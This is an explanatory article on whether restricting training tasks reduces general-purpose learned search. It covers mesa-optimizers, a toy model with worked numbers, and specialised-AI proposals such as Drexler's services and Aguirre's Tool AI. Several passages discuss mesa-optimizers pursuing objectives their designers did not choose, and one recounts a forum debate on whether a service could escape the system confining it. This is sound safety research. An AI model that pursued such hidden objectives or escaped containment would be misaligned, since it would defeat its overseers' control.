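# Narrow training as a way to discourage general-purpose learned search

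## Learned search, memorized responses and what makes training narrow

Task restriction is a proposal in AI safety to limit the variety of tasks on which developers train a system, so that the system is less likely to acquire a general ability to search for plans. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) put the idea forward in one short paragraph of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They had argued that varied environments push a trained network towards searching for good actions, and they inferred that keeping the tasks highly restricted might reduce this push. A network can act well either by producing a stored response or by working one out on the spot, and the proposal depends on this distinction.

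### How training produces a procedure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of telling cats from dogs in colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. The input is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the output is 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. Programmers choose the form of the function and a measure of error. An automatic process, called the base optimizer, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error over a set of examples. The base optimizer is usually some version of gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the error. The training distribution is the range of examples, tasks or environments that the process draws on, and how often each occurs.

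Nobody writes down the steps a trained network uses to get from pixels to an answer. Training produces those steps, which Hubinger and colleagues call the learned algorithm. The error measure applies only to outputs, so two learned algorithms that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same error, however differently they work inside. In the simplest case, a network could memorize the right answer to every training picture and still fail on new ones, which is why, as Hanada explains, developers hold some examples back for testing.

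A tic-tac-toe player will never lose by always making the first move that applies from a short list: complete a line, block the opponent's line, make two threats at once, block a double threat, take the centre, take the corner opposite the opponent's, take any other corner, take a side. A table with one answer per position would also work, since the game has only 765 essentially different positions. A network that plays in either way has a heuristic policy, which is a learned set of direct responses to situations that doesn't compare alternatives when the system runs. Hubinger and colleagues use tic-tac-toe as their example of a task for which the base optimizer doesn't have to produce anything more complex.

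If a maze is always the same, a fixed list of turns is enough to solve it, but that list is useless in a maze that was not part of the training. A procedure that works on unseen mazes might start at the entrance, note every square one step away, extend each of those branches by another step, drop the branches that end in walls, and stop when one reaches the exit. A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, speeds this up by favouring promising branches, for instance those that end a short straight-line distance from the exit. A network that carries out something of this kind internally is doing learned search, which means it evaluates possible actions or plans and selects among them by their expected results. Its weights need not hold the route through any particular maze, but it has to repeat the computation for every new one.

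Real networks may fall somewhere between learned search and memorized responses. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov treats search as a matter of degree, with a process counting as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. A* is near the high end of this scale and a thermostat is near the low end.

### Search tied to one domain, and general-purpose search

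A maze-solver can be excellent at mazes and have no use elsewhere. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a network roughly like this, trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network stores planned moves and discards those that run into obstacles, but its rules concern changes of position on a grid, which ties its search to that sort of puzzle.

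General-purpose search also works on problems unlike those in training. John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) describes it as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Wentworth illustrates this with jobs that one person did over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He considers the key property of such a search to be that it is retargetable, meaning that the same machinery can plan for a different goal when given one.

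Wentworth and Vendrov use "search" in slightly different senses. Wentworth points out that efficient planners rarely list whole plans and score them. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a free hour in the calendar, and picks the shop afterwards. Wentworth still counts this as search. Vendrov, in the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replied that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and that this is "not very search-like". The difference matters because a finding that a network never enumerates candidate plans would be strong evidence against search in Vendrov's sense but very little evidence against it in Wentworth's.

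Safety researchers worry mainly about general-purpose learned search. Hubinger and colleagues single out optimizers whose objectives and search procedures "generalize to the real world". In their toy example, developers train a system to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, so the system may have learned either objective. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, a system that learned to reach red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. If its search covers only mazes, the error does no harm outside them. A system whose search covers money, computers and people could, with a comparable error in its objective, find effective ways to reach an outcome nobody wanted, using means its designers never considered. It would also handle unfamiliar circumstances better than a system that relies on memorized responses,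 because it works out a new plan each time.

Wentworth also worries that a system might suddenly gain ability in many areas at once when general-purpose search first forms inside it. In the same post, Wentworth treats retargetability as an opportunity too, because engineers who could locate the search might be able to point it at a goal they choose.

### Mesa-optimizers, and the lack of a test for them

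Hubinger and colleagues coined the word *mesa-optimizer*, with *mesa* meant as the opposite of *meta*, for a trained network that itself performs optimization, possibly for an objective its designers did not choose. Training such a network involves two optimizers. The base optimizer searches over weights, and the network searches over actions or plans when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

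Behaviour alone does not show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it optimizes nothing; its designer did the optimizing. Similarly, a network might act well because it searches or because training gave it good heuristics.

No agreed test exists for telling whether a model has learned to search or has memorized responses. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons in 2019. Researchers could see little of what happens inside neural networks, and they had no general, precise definition of "optimizer" to test against. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". The definition used in the 2019 paper may even exclude humans, its main example of a mesa-optimizer, because the brain presumably contains no explicit objective function that the rest of it maximizes.

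Use of the term "mesa-optimization" has also spread to transformers, the network design behind most language models. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) applies it to them on the evidence that the next item in a sequence becomes easier to read off from the network's internal activity at deeper layers and with longer inputs. This is consistent with the network gradually improving an internal prediction model, which it could do without ever choosing between courses of action.

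Lacking a test for learned search, researchers look for signs of it. An appendix to *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists some signs of planning in trained agents (programs that act in an environment). Researchers should be able to recover information about consequences several steps ahead from the agent's internal state, well above a suitable baseline, and the agent should revise a plan when its route is blocked or inferior. Other signs, such as plans that grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, make sense only for a puzzle like Sokoban, so the list would need changes before it could be used on a language model. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a more general method, which defines an ideal agent by a balance of curiosity and control over its surroundings and detects mesa-optimizers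 by how close they come to that ideal. This is one author's proposal, and using it requires accepting its definition of agency.

### What "narrow" can mean

"Narrow training" can mean training on few tasks, with little variation within each task, or on data about few subjects. Training can be narrow in one of these ways without being narrow in the others.

Chess is a single task with one set of rules and one aim, but it has a vast number of possible positions. Whether training a network only on chess is narrow therefore depends on whether we count tasks or situations.

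The reverse is easy to arrange in robotics. The benchmark in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) has 18 kinds of object for a robot to pick up and 55 or 56 household scenes for each. A developer could choose 18 tasks with one room each, or the single task of lifting a fork in 56 different rooms.

Training can cover many subjects even when it involves only one task and one format. For example, a model that learns only to continue encyclopedia articles needs information about volcanoes, treaties and beetles to do it well.

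What an agent learns can depend on which features of its training tasks vary. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world in which an agent combines and transforms objects, in the right order, to make a goal object. The agent is told the goal and has to learn the recipe. The experimenters could change the map, the objects, or the shape of the recipe (how many steps it has and which products feed into which) while holding the other two fixed. They trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched them to another. The more any of the three varied in the first set, the less the agents' success rate dropped at the switch. But when the experimenters later retested the agents on the first set, only variety in recipe shape had clearly improved performance. Their explanation is that an agent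 can reuse the order of steps it has learned when the map or the objects change, while each new recipe shape requires a different order. These results suggest that the number of tasks alone is a poor measure of narrowness, though the experiment measured success rates and did not look for search inside the agents.

Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their number of environment instances is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment at several levels. They compare an environment whose broad features stay the same while its details vary randomly with one that has two distinct categories, each fairly uniform, and they leave open which has more instances. Anyone who proposes narrow training therefore has to specify what should stay small.

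### Training in stages

Language models complicate the picture because developers train them in stages. Earlier networks typically learned one task each, such as translation or judging the sentiment of a text, from data that people had labelled. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how this gave way to pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across very large amounts of text, mostly from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computation. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In-context learning happens after training and does not change the weights. A user puts a few examples of a new task into the input, and the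 model continues the pattern. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks, and an inner loop, in which the model adapts to the examples in its input. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, note that in-context learning can work even for patterns absent from training, by mechanisms that are still largely unknown. In their analysis, the examples have the same effect on the output as a small temporary adjustment to some of the weights.

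A radiology model made this way gets very broad training first and narrow training last. Any general procedures that formed in pretraining may still be there.

### Where the views divide

The most basic disagreement is over whether variety in training determines what a network learns. Hubinger and colleagues and Wentworth expect varied problems to favour search, because one compact procedure can replace many stored responses. Vendrov expects gradient descent, which works within fixed limits on computation and memory, to favour bundles of heuristics in most settings, though randomized mazes may be an exception. The question was still open in 2026, when the forum post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* described language models as large collections of simple mechanisms. One commenter replied that language models working as agents do use general-purpose search, to the extent that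 they are agents.

If variety in training does matter, it is unclear how little is enough for search to form. A single game might be enough. People disagree about whether search confined to a game is a danger or a harmless by-product, and about whether a system without search would be safe. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that many separate services, each with restricted training, might together offer what one general system offers and stay competitive with it. People dispute this, and they also disagree about whether restricting training can still achieve anything for systems that begin with pretraining on broad data.

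## The argument that fewer training tasks mean less learned search

Most possible behaviors in an environment are bad, so something has to select the good ones. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that any given level of performance requires some minimum amount of this selection, and that either the training process or the trained network can do it. They argue for restricting tasks because more varied training increases the advantage of having the network do the selection.

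### Selecting in training or at run time

They call the amount of selection "optimization power" and measure it in bits, where one bit is one halving of the set of options. Choosing one option out of 32 takes five bits, because five halvings reduce 32 to one. A policy is a complete way of behaving, with an action for every situation. Suppose only one policy in a thousand performs well enough. Halving the set of policies three times leaves an eighth of them, nearly all bad, so it can't guarantee a good result. That takes about ten halvings. A stricter standard leaves fewer acceptable policies and so requires more halvings. They note that the same reasoning applies if we ask for good average performance instead of a guaranteed minimum.

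The base optimizer can supply these bits by adjusting the weights until the network's stored responses are very good, or the network can supply them when it runs, by comparing possible actions in its current situation. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes much the same distinction between direct optimization, which picks whatever scores best in the case at hand, and amortized optimization, which learns a mapping from inputs to solutions ahead of time.

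For many models in 2019, developers spent far more computation on training than on running the model, so Hubinger and colleagues expected most networks to be collections of highly tuned heuristics. They made exceptions for Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written procedure that explores possible continuations from the current position with guidance from a trained network. A network that had to play chess well without this procedure would plausibly have to learn something like tree search.

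They attribute the advantage of search in these games to how varied and branching the games are. A heuristic that training builds in has to work in every position the network will meet, whereas a search only has to find a good move for the current position. Search also helps with unfamiliar positions, because a network that searches can start work on one immediately, while the base optimizer can only change the weights afterwards.

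### The toy model

Suppose an environment comes in N versions, or instances, and each needs a completely different policy. Training supplies a total of P bits of optimization, and P should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The network supplies x more bits itself in whichever instance it encounters, and training it to do this uses f(x) of the P bits.

The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's stored responses. Since no two instances share a policy, each instance gets only one Nth of that tuning. The network's own x bits all go to the instance at hand. The total for each instance is therefore

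(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that the base optimizer settles on the x that makes this total largest. There are two limits. The cost f(x) can't exceed P, and x has some ceiling, because a network has only so much computing power when it runs.

The formula describes a tradeoff between search and tuning to each instance. Suppose the next bit of search would take 20 training bits. With 10 instances, each would lose two bits of tuning to gain one bit of search, so the search isn't worth adding. With 100 instances, each would lose only a fifth of a bit, so it is. Training keeps adding search until the next bit takes N training bits, where N is the number of instances.

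As N grows with x held fixed, the tuning term shrinks towards zero and only x is left. The paper describes this as x coming to "dominate", and Hubinger confirmed that reading in the discussion under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument that he posted with van Merwijk and colleagues. The limit shows that tuning becomes useless when there are very many instances. How much search remains when there are few depends on f, for which the paper gives no formula.

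### An illustration with numbers

The following figures illustrate the model and do not come from the paper. Let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x squared, so that each further unit of search uses more of the training budget than the one before. The best x is N/2, up to a limit of x = 100, where search uses the whole budget.

| Instances (N) | Search per instance (x) | Tuning per instance | Total | Total without search |
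|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search supplies about half a percent of the total, and a network that never searched would do almost as well. With a thousand instances, search supplies all of it. Narrow training therefore greatly reduces search in this example but never removes it. Even with a single instance, the best x is half a bit, because the first small amount of search takes almost no optimization.

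However, gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues observe that a network might need a significant portion of an optimization algorithm before its performance starts to improve. Suppose that any search at all requires a fixed 2,500 training bits on top of x squared. Search then helps only when N is above 100. At N = 80, the best network that searches gets 113.75 bits per instance, against 125 for a network with tuned responses alone. At N = 120, the network that searches gets 92.5 bits, against 83.3. As N passes 100, the best x jumps from zero to about 50.

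Narrow training therefore prevents learned search only if a network needs many training bits to begin learning it, either as a fixed initial amount or as a high rate per bit of search. If each bit of search required 100 training bits, for example, a network with fewer than 100 instances would again learn none. If a network needs few training bits to begin, narrow training reduces search but doesn't eliminate it. Experiments have found thresholds in the number of training tasks at which networks move from memorizing to a general solution, but a general solution need not involve search, so these thresholds don't show how many training bits a network needs to begin learning search.

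### The "task restriction" passage

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might "keep the tasks on which AI systems are trained highly restricted". One way to do this, they suggest, could be to build many separate AI services, an idea they take from Eric Drexler.

The wording is tentative, and the model supports nothing stronger. The passage doesn't specify how restricted the tasks have to be. In the example with a fixed cost, cutting N from 1,000 to 200 would leave the amount of search unchanged, since the training budget is the binding limit at both values, while cutting N from 120 to 80 would eliminate search. A developer who didn't know the threshold could give up a lot of variety without reducing search. Even one task might be too many, because according to the paper, a general maze-solving procedure may be simpler to encode than the list of turns for one long maze.

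The paper also discusses restricting the content of tasks rather than their number. People often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts people will probably have to reason about optimization, and it may be able to use the same machinery to do its own optimization. Tasks that don't benefit from modelling people would then be less likely to produce mesa-optimizers. This restriction would be hard to keep to, because when people produced the training data, modelling them may help even with tasks that have nothing to do with people.

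A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* tested the reasoning by replacing "optimization" with other words. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesize as a result, and one that can reason about arithmetic might be able to do sums, though probably with different machinery. The commenter allowed that optimization might be an exception because it is so generic. I think the argument needs optimization to be an exception, and the paper doesn't establish that it is.

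### Plants, animals and evolution

The paper illustrates the toy model with biology, where evolution is the base optimizer and an organism's way of behaving is the learned algorithm. The natural world is highly diverse, so evolution has to spread its optimization power across a very wide range of situations. Where it tunes behaviour directly, as in plants, the behaviour has to be very simple. Animals with nervous systems can behave in much more complex ways because they do some optimization themselves, using information from their immediate surroundings. Humans are the extreme case, and Hubinger and colleagues attribute much of the human advantage in unfamiliar environments to this internal optimization. The division between plants and animals isn't clean, though, because according to the retelling in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), evolution also optimized animals very mechanically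 for a long time.

The example shows that a process with no foresight can produce an optimizer. It is weaker evidence that variety was the cause, or that gradient descent would do the same. Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison between evolution and machine learning "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution applied billions of times more optimization power to the learning inside each organism than to the outer process of selection, and discarded each learner soon afterwards. AI developers, by contrast, avoid using computation on comparably wasteful outer processes, such as massive searches over network designs. On this reading, a training run is the closest counterpart to an animal's lifetime of learning. The history of animals would then be weak evidence about what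 a training run produces inside a network.

Evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues expect this "information funnel" to favour compact designs, and search is one way to make a complex policy compact. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses the same difference to argue that the human case doesn't carry over to current networks. If that is right, brains may search partly because the genome can carry only limited information, and a network could face equally varied tasks without the same pressure towards search.

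### Tasks that overlap, and what N counts

The assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy is false for many real tasks. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed to pretraining, which works because tasks have a lot in common. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did well on a range of tasks using the same policy of predicting text.

Overlap between tasks weakens the pressure towards search. Suppose the 100 instances in the first numerical example fall into ten groups, and one policy is good enough for each group. Training then has to tune ten policies instead of 100, and the best x drops from 50 to 5. A developer with 100 overlapping tasks might therefore create no more pressure towards search than one with ten unrelated tasks.

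Conversely, restricting a system to chess would cut the number of tasks to one but leave N enormous, since Hubinger and colleagues treat chess as a highly varied environment. Under this model, developers should limit the number of separate policies their system needs, which they can't count by looking at a list of tasks.

N also depends on the level at which one divides an environment. The paper's remedy is to imagine N fixed at every level but one and consider the effect of more variety at that level. This works as a thought experiment, but it is less useful for choosing between two real training sets, which will usually differ at several levels at once.

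### What the bits leave out

P and x are both measured in bits, but it isn't obvious how to count the bits in a training run. A reader commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space. The reader suggested taking the share of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network, and counting the halvings needed to reach it. If one setting in a million does as well, training has supplied about 20 bits. The reader admitted that this isn't rigorous, because the weights form a continuous space with no natural total size. Even with a better measure, the model would add bits used to choose weights to bits used to choose actions, as though the two were interchangeable.

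The argument also assumes that search at run time takes no capacity away from the network's other computation, up to the ceiling on x. Ivan Vendrov's objection in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* applies here. Gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size, which Vendrov illustrates with limits of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any of this capacity used for search is unavailable for running a better set of responses. A crude search that compares candidates one at a time must look at 32 of them to get five bits, and about a quadrillion to get 50. Better methods need far fewer, but a low enough ceiling would limit search however varied the training was.

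Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this. They expect a penalty on running time to push the base optimizer towards working out heuristics in advance, which would disfavour mesa-optimizers. If they're right, limiting run-time computation would also discourage search, even without narrow tasks. The toy model can represent such a limit only as a cap on x.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether varied tasks need search. In the discussion under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Shah expected that with enough capacity and training time, a very large set of learned heuristics could play chess well. Shah also pointed out that search generalizes only when a system can tell which options it has, where each leads and how good the results would be. In the model, x bits of search are worth x bits in any instance, but a network that mispredicts the consequences of its actions in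 a new environment would get less out of them.

Hubinger replied that it was a matter of degree, since heuristics can do fairly well and optimization on top of them does better. Another participant made up a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text, and after each turn a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, replaces the string with its output. The first player wins if the result after ten turns begins with a 1. No usable pattern links moves to outcomes, so a player apparently has to try out the continuations. Shah agreed and limited the claim about heuristics to "realistic" tasks, but could not yet define that category.

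The toy model clarifies the disagreement. With P = 10,000 and N = 100, tuning alone gives each instance 100 bits. If 90 bits are enough for the task, it doesn't require search, and Shah's point holds. But the model's base optimizer maximizes the total, which in the first numerical example is 125, with search. Real training stops somewhere between what is enough for the task and the maximum, when developers run out of budget or further gains become too small to matter.

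### Whether search costs the same in every environment

The most important assumption for task restriction, stated in a footnote, is that a network needs the same amount of training to become an x-bit searcher whether its environment is varied or uniform. In the model, this amount is f(x), which does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same wherever it is applied.

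Shah called this "blatantly false" in the discussion under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, unless only agents like AIXI, a theoretical agent far too demanding to build, count as optimizers. Humans wouldn't count by that standard. Shah argued that a practical searcher has built-in knowledge of its domain, so it doesn't repeat work already done in training. Structure in a problem can also make search much easier. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way roads is hard in general but easy if the roads never loop back. Finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions is also hard in general but easy if each condition involves only two of the values.

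Hubinger agreed that the difficulty of learning to optimize would vary with the environment and that the footnote shouldn't have claimed complete independence. The published version describes this difficulty as "relatively independent" of the environment. Hubinger still argued that environments probably differ mostly in how much optimization they need, and much less in how hard it is to acquire the ability to optimize. Shah had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

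How much narrow training reduces search depends on who is right. In the first example, f(x) was x squared, and narrowing the training from 100 instances to 10 cut search from 50 bits to 5. Suppose f(x) also rises with the number of instances, N, and has the same value as before at N = 100. If it rises with the square root of N, the same narrowing cuts search only to about 16 bits. If it rises in proportion to N, the best x is 50 with either 10 or 100 instances, so narrowing has no effect. If it rises faster still, narrow training leads to more search, because a uniform environment makes search so much easier to learn. For Hubinger's side of the dispute to hold, f(x) can rise with N, but it must rise more slowly than N does.

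There is a little evidence that the cost rises with variety. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) study agents that learn during training how to adapt to a new task when they run. They write that such research has mostly dealt with minor variations of a single task, and that more general behaviour is hard to get without facing the problems of training one system on many tasks at once. That is roughly what we would see if f grew with N. However, adapting to a task isn't the same as searching over plans, and training on many tasks at once may make good heuristics harder to learn too. Grigsby and colleagues also don't treat the difficulty as permanent, since their paper is about a way to overcome it. So this evidence somewhat supports Shah's argument, but it doesn't show how fast the cost grows.

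Shah's objection also affects which kind of search a network would learn. If search is easy to learn in a uniform environment because knowledge of that environment is built into it, it should work well there and poorly elsewhere. The toy model can't represent this difference because it uses a single x for every kind of search. A network trained only on chess could have a large x and still be unable to plan anything except chess moves. On this view, narrow training might keep search from becoming general-purpose even if it doesn't reduce the amount of search.

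## Proposals to build specialised systems in place of general ones

The AI services that Hubinger and colleagues borrowed from the engineer Eric Drexler are less narrow than their suggestion implies. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler gives each service a bounded job but allows its training to cover almost anything. Most other proposals for specialised AI also leave training largely unrestricted, and instead limit things such as the tools a system can use or the purposes people may use it for. These limits can make AI safer without making a network any less likely to learn general-purpose search.

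### Comprehensive AI Services

Safety researchers had often pictured advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler thinks this picture is modelled too closely on human minds. Companies mostly use AI for services such as translation, image recognition and internet search, and Drexler expects them to keep adding services until there is one for practically every task, often at a superhuman level. Drexler calls this outcome Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), and recommends that developers continue to work towards it, as he thinks they already do.

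Drexler describes a service as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". In his main example, translation, the system receives text, and its job ends when it outputs the translation. A very good translation system might need to know a lot about chemistry, history and psychology, but seizing more computers or preventing people from switching it off would only interfere with translating the sentence at hand. Drexler therefore expects that even superhuman services need not seek survival or resources, since these mainly help with goals that extend indefinitely into the future.

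Drexler also argues that stronger optimization makes a system less dangerous when its task is bounded, although many people assume the opposite. Abilities that don't help with the task still use memory and computation, so training that penalises this use will remove them, and stronger optimization will remove more of them. An efficient translation system, for example, will never plan a vehicle's route. The same should apply to scheming, because looking for devious plans also takes computation.

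Drexler's argument requires the objective to be bounded in space, time and scope, and to penalise both resource use and effects outside the task. Even then, it is a stronger reason to expect little wasted effort than to expect no general machinery. If a service has to plan to do its job, and a compact general planner uses no more resources than a specialised one, training would not favour the specialised planner. The general planner would not spend computation on anything outside the task, but someone could still give it a different goal.

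In a 2019 forum post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah summarised Drexler's report and raised a similar worry. Shah thought it reasonable to expect systems that specialise in bounded tasks and don't search broadly for long-term plans, but "would still worry about inner optimizers" (another name for mesa-optimizers).

Readers of Shah's post also argued about whether a service might find a way out of the computer system that confines it. Shah thought it wouldn't, provided that competence takes practice. On this view, a first attempt to escape would be clumsy and wouldn't help with the task, so training would discourage it and the system would never get the practice it needed. Donald Hobson, a commenter, replied that an algorithm that gets stuck so easily wouldn't be very intelligent, since people can notice that a good plan probably exists, work it out and carry it out successfully.

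Hobson describes something close to general-purpose search. Shah's defence works for systems that learn each skill by trial and error, so it assumes that services lack such search. A bounded objective is a second layer of protection if services do lack it, but has to provide nearly all the protection if they don't.

### Broad training for bounded jobs

One chapter of Drexler's report argues that a task can be bounded even when the system's knowledge of the world is not, and he doesn't rely on narrow training to keep out general-purpose search. The chapter's evidence is a Google translation system from 2016 that handled 12 language pairs with a single network. The network had 278 million parameters, no more than the version for one pair, and it did almost as well as the best single-pair systems. Sentences with the same meaning had similar representations inside it whatever the language, which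 suggests that it had learned something about meaning in general. Drexler finds this reassuring because the system still did nothing except translate. It should be less reassuring to anyone who hopes that training on a single task will keep a network's internal workings narrow, although a general representation of meaning is a long way from general-purpose search.

Drexler even accepts open-ended training. Researchers were already building agents that explore simulated worlds out of something like curiosity and plan using learned models of those worlds. Drexler thinks this may be necessary for human-like skills. If it produced a troublesome agent, developers could use that agent's abilities to build smaller systems that have the useful skills but lack the information and goals that would make them dangerous. But Hubinger and colleagues expect this sort of varied training to produce mesa-optimizers,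 so the plan depends on the smaller systems not inheriting the dangerous information and goals. Drexler acknowledges that human-like learning brings "unique risks".

In Drexler's account, developers can constrain a service by limiting the information it receives, compressing what it knows into a smaller model, resetting its memory between jobs, or training it on a focused curriculum. Only the focused curriculum resembles task restriction.

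Drexler also suggests that a system that can call on an efficient outside tool during training gains little by developing the same ability internally. Drexler has components such as vision systems and physical models in mind, but the reasoning should extend to planning. A network that always had access to a separate planner, whose plans people could read, would be under less pressure to learn a hidden planner of its own. The chess programs that combine a network with hand-written tree search are a step in this direction.

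### How narrow services could add up to a general system

Drexler argues that a collection of specialised systems can handle tasks that none of them was built for, because one of the services it can provide is building new specialists. On his view, general intelligence is the ability to keep acquiring new abilities, and a collection can have it even if no single member does.

Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space and handles the requests that fall within it. A request that falls in a gap between regions goes to a slower and more resource-intensive service that trains a new system for it. If that fails, the request goes to research services that can try new designs and training methods. Engineers can match requests to services with a known kind of technique, representing both as lists of numbers and looking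 for the closest match. The online retailer Alibaba has already matched customers with products this way on a scale of billions.

The economic argument for a collection of specialised systems is the division of labour. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another from day to day, so a company gains little by having one system do all three. Specialisation can also appear without anyone planning it. In one translation system that Drexler describes, a managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few small networks from a pool of thousands. These networks all started with the same design, but each came to specialise in particular kinds of text during training.

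The services that build other services are the hardest to see as specialised. Drexler expects them to consist of narrower parts too, such as one that recommends network designs and another that chooses algorithms. But some service has to take an unfamiliar request and work out which parts to use. That service would have to be trained on a great variety of requests, so by the reasoning of Hubinger and colleagues, it is the one most likely to learn general-purpose search.

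### Avoiding the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) begins by defining the system people want to avoid, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three, and that a system with all three at or above the top human level could replace people wholesale and would be very hard to control. Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, has made much the same case.

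The proposal still allows systems that excel in one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in its domain but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car that drove better than any human would be both autonomous and intelligent, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it could only drive. Aguirre calls systems that don't combine high levels of all three "Tool AI" and expects them to deliver most of what people want from AI, including advances in medicine and science. People could also combine these tools into larger systems, as long as humans kept oversight.

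Aguirre wants governments to enforce the limit. They would cap the computation used to train and run AI systems, partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if nobody proved negligence. Developers of more limited systems could be exempt. Regulation would become stricter as systems became more capable and dangerous.

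The liability rule addresses an old objection to specialised AI. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern both worried that people wouldn't be able to resist giving a tool more general abilities, because each task they hand over makes it more helpful. Competition between developers would increase the temptation. Strict liability wouldn't remove it, but would make giving in more expensive.

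The three properties describe what a finished system can do, so they are a limited guide to whether it contains learned search. Our self-driving car might contain a network trained only on driving, or a large general model connected only to a steering wheel. Both cars have low generality in use, but only the second might contain a planner that would be useful to a hacker.

Developers can limit an agent's autonomy by confining it to a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions have no outside effects. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model for simple jobs. To limit generality, they can filter the pretraining data or use "machine unlearning", which suppresses particular abilities after training. Filtering and unlearning mostly target hazardous subjects, such as biological weapons. A model that has unlearned virology can still write software and negotiate contracts, so it remains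 a general system. Unlearning is also fragile. The best methods have withstood only a few hundred steps of further training meant to restore the lost abilities.

### What the proposals restrict

The proposals differ in whether they restrict the training data, the objective and time horizon, the system's tools and access, or what people may use it for.

Restricting the training data comes closest to restricting the task. Evan Hubinger's "STEM AI", a proposal from 2020, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The purpose is to avoid modelling people, so the model would lack knowledge it could use to deceive them. The problems would still vary a great deal, so the proposal doesn't obviously reduce the pressure towards search. A model could become an excellent general problem-solver by training on mathematics and engineering alone.

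In November 2025 Microsoft announced a team that would pursue superintelligence in particular domains, with medical diagnosis among the first. This plan is harder to classify, because a system with a specialised purpose can still be built from a general model. A developer could train a diagnostic network only on medical records, or fine-tune a general language model on medicine and instruct it to refuse other subjects, and patients might not be able to tell which it had done.

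| What developers restrict | Example | Effect on learned search |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and tasks | Drexler's focused curricula; STEM AI | May make general-purpose search less likely to form |
| Objective and time horizon | Drexler's bounded services | Directs any search at short, limited jobs |
| Tools and access | Sandboxes | Limits what the system can do with the plans it finds |
| Permitted use | A general model sold only for medical questions | None |

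One way to tell a restricted general model from a specialised one is to imagine lifting the restriction. If an employee takes a general model out of its sandbox or deletes the instruction to discuss only medicine, all its other abilities are available at once. A network trained only on medical records would need new training to gain other abilities.

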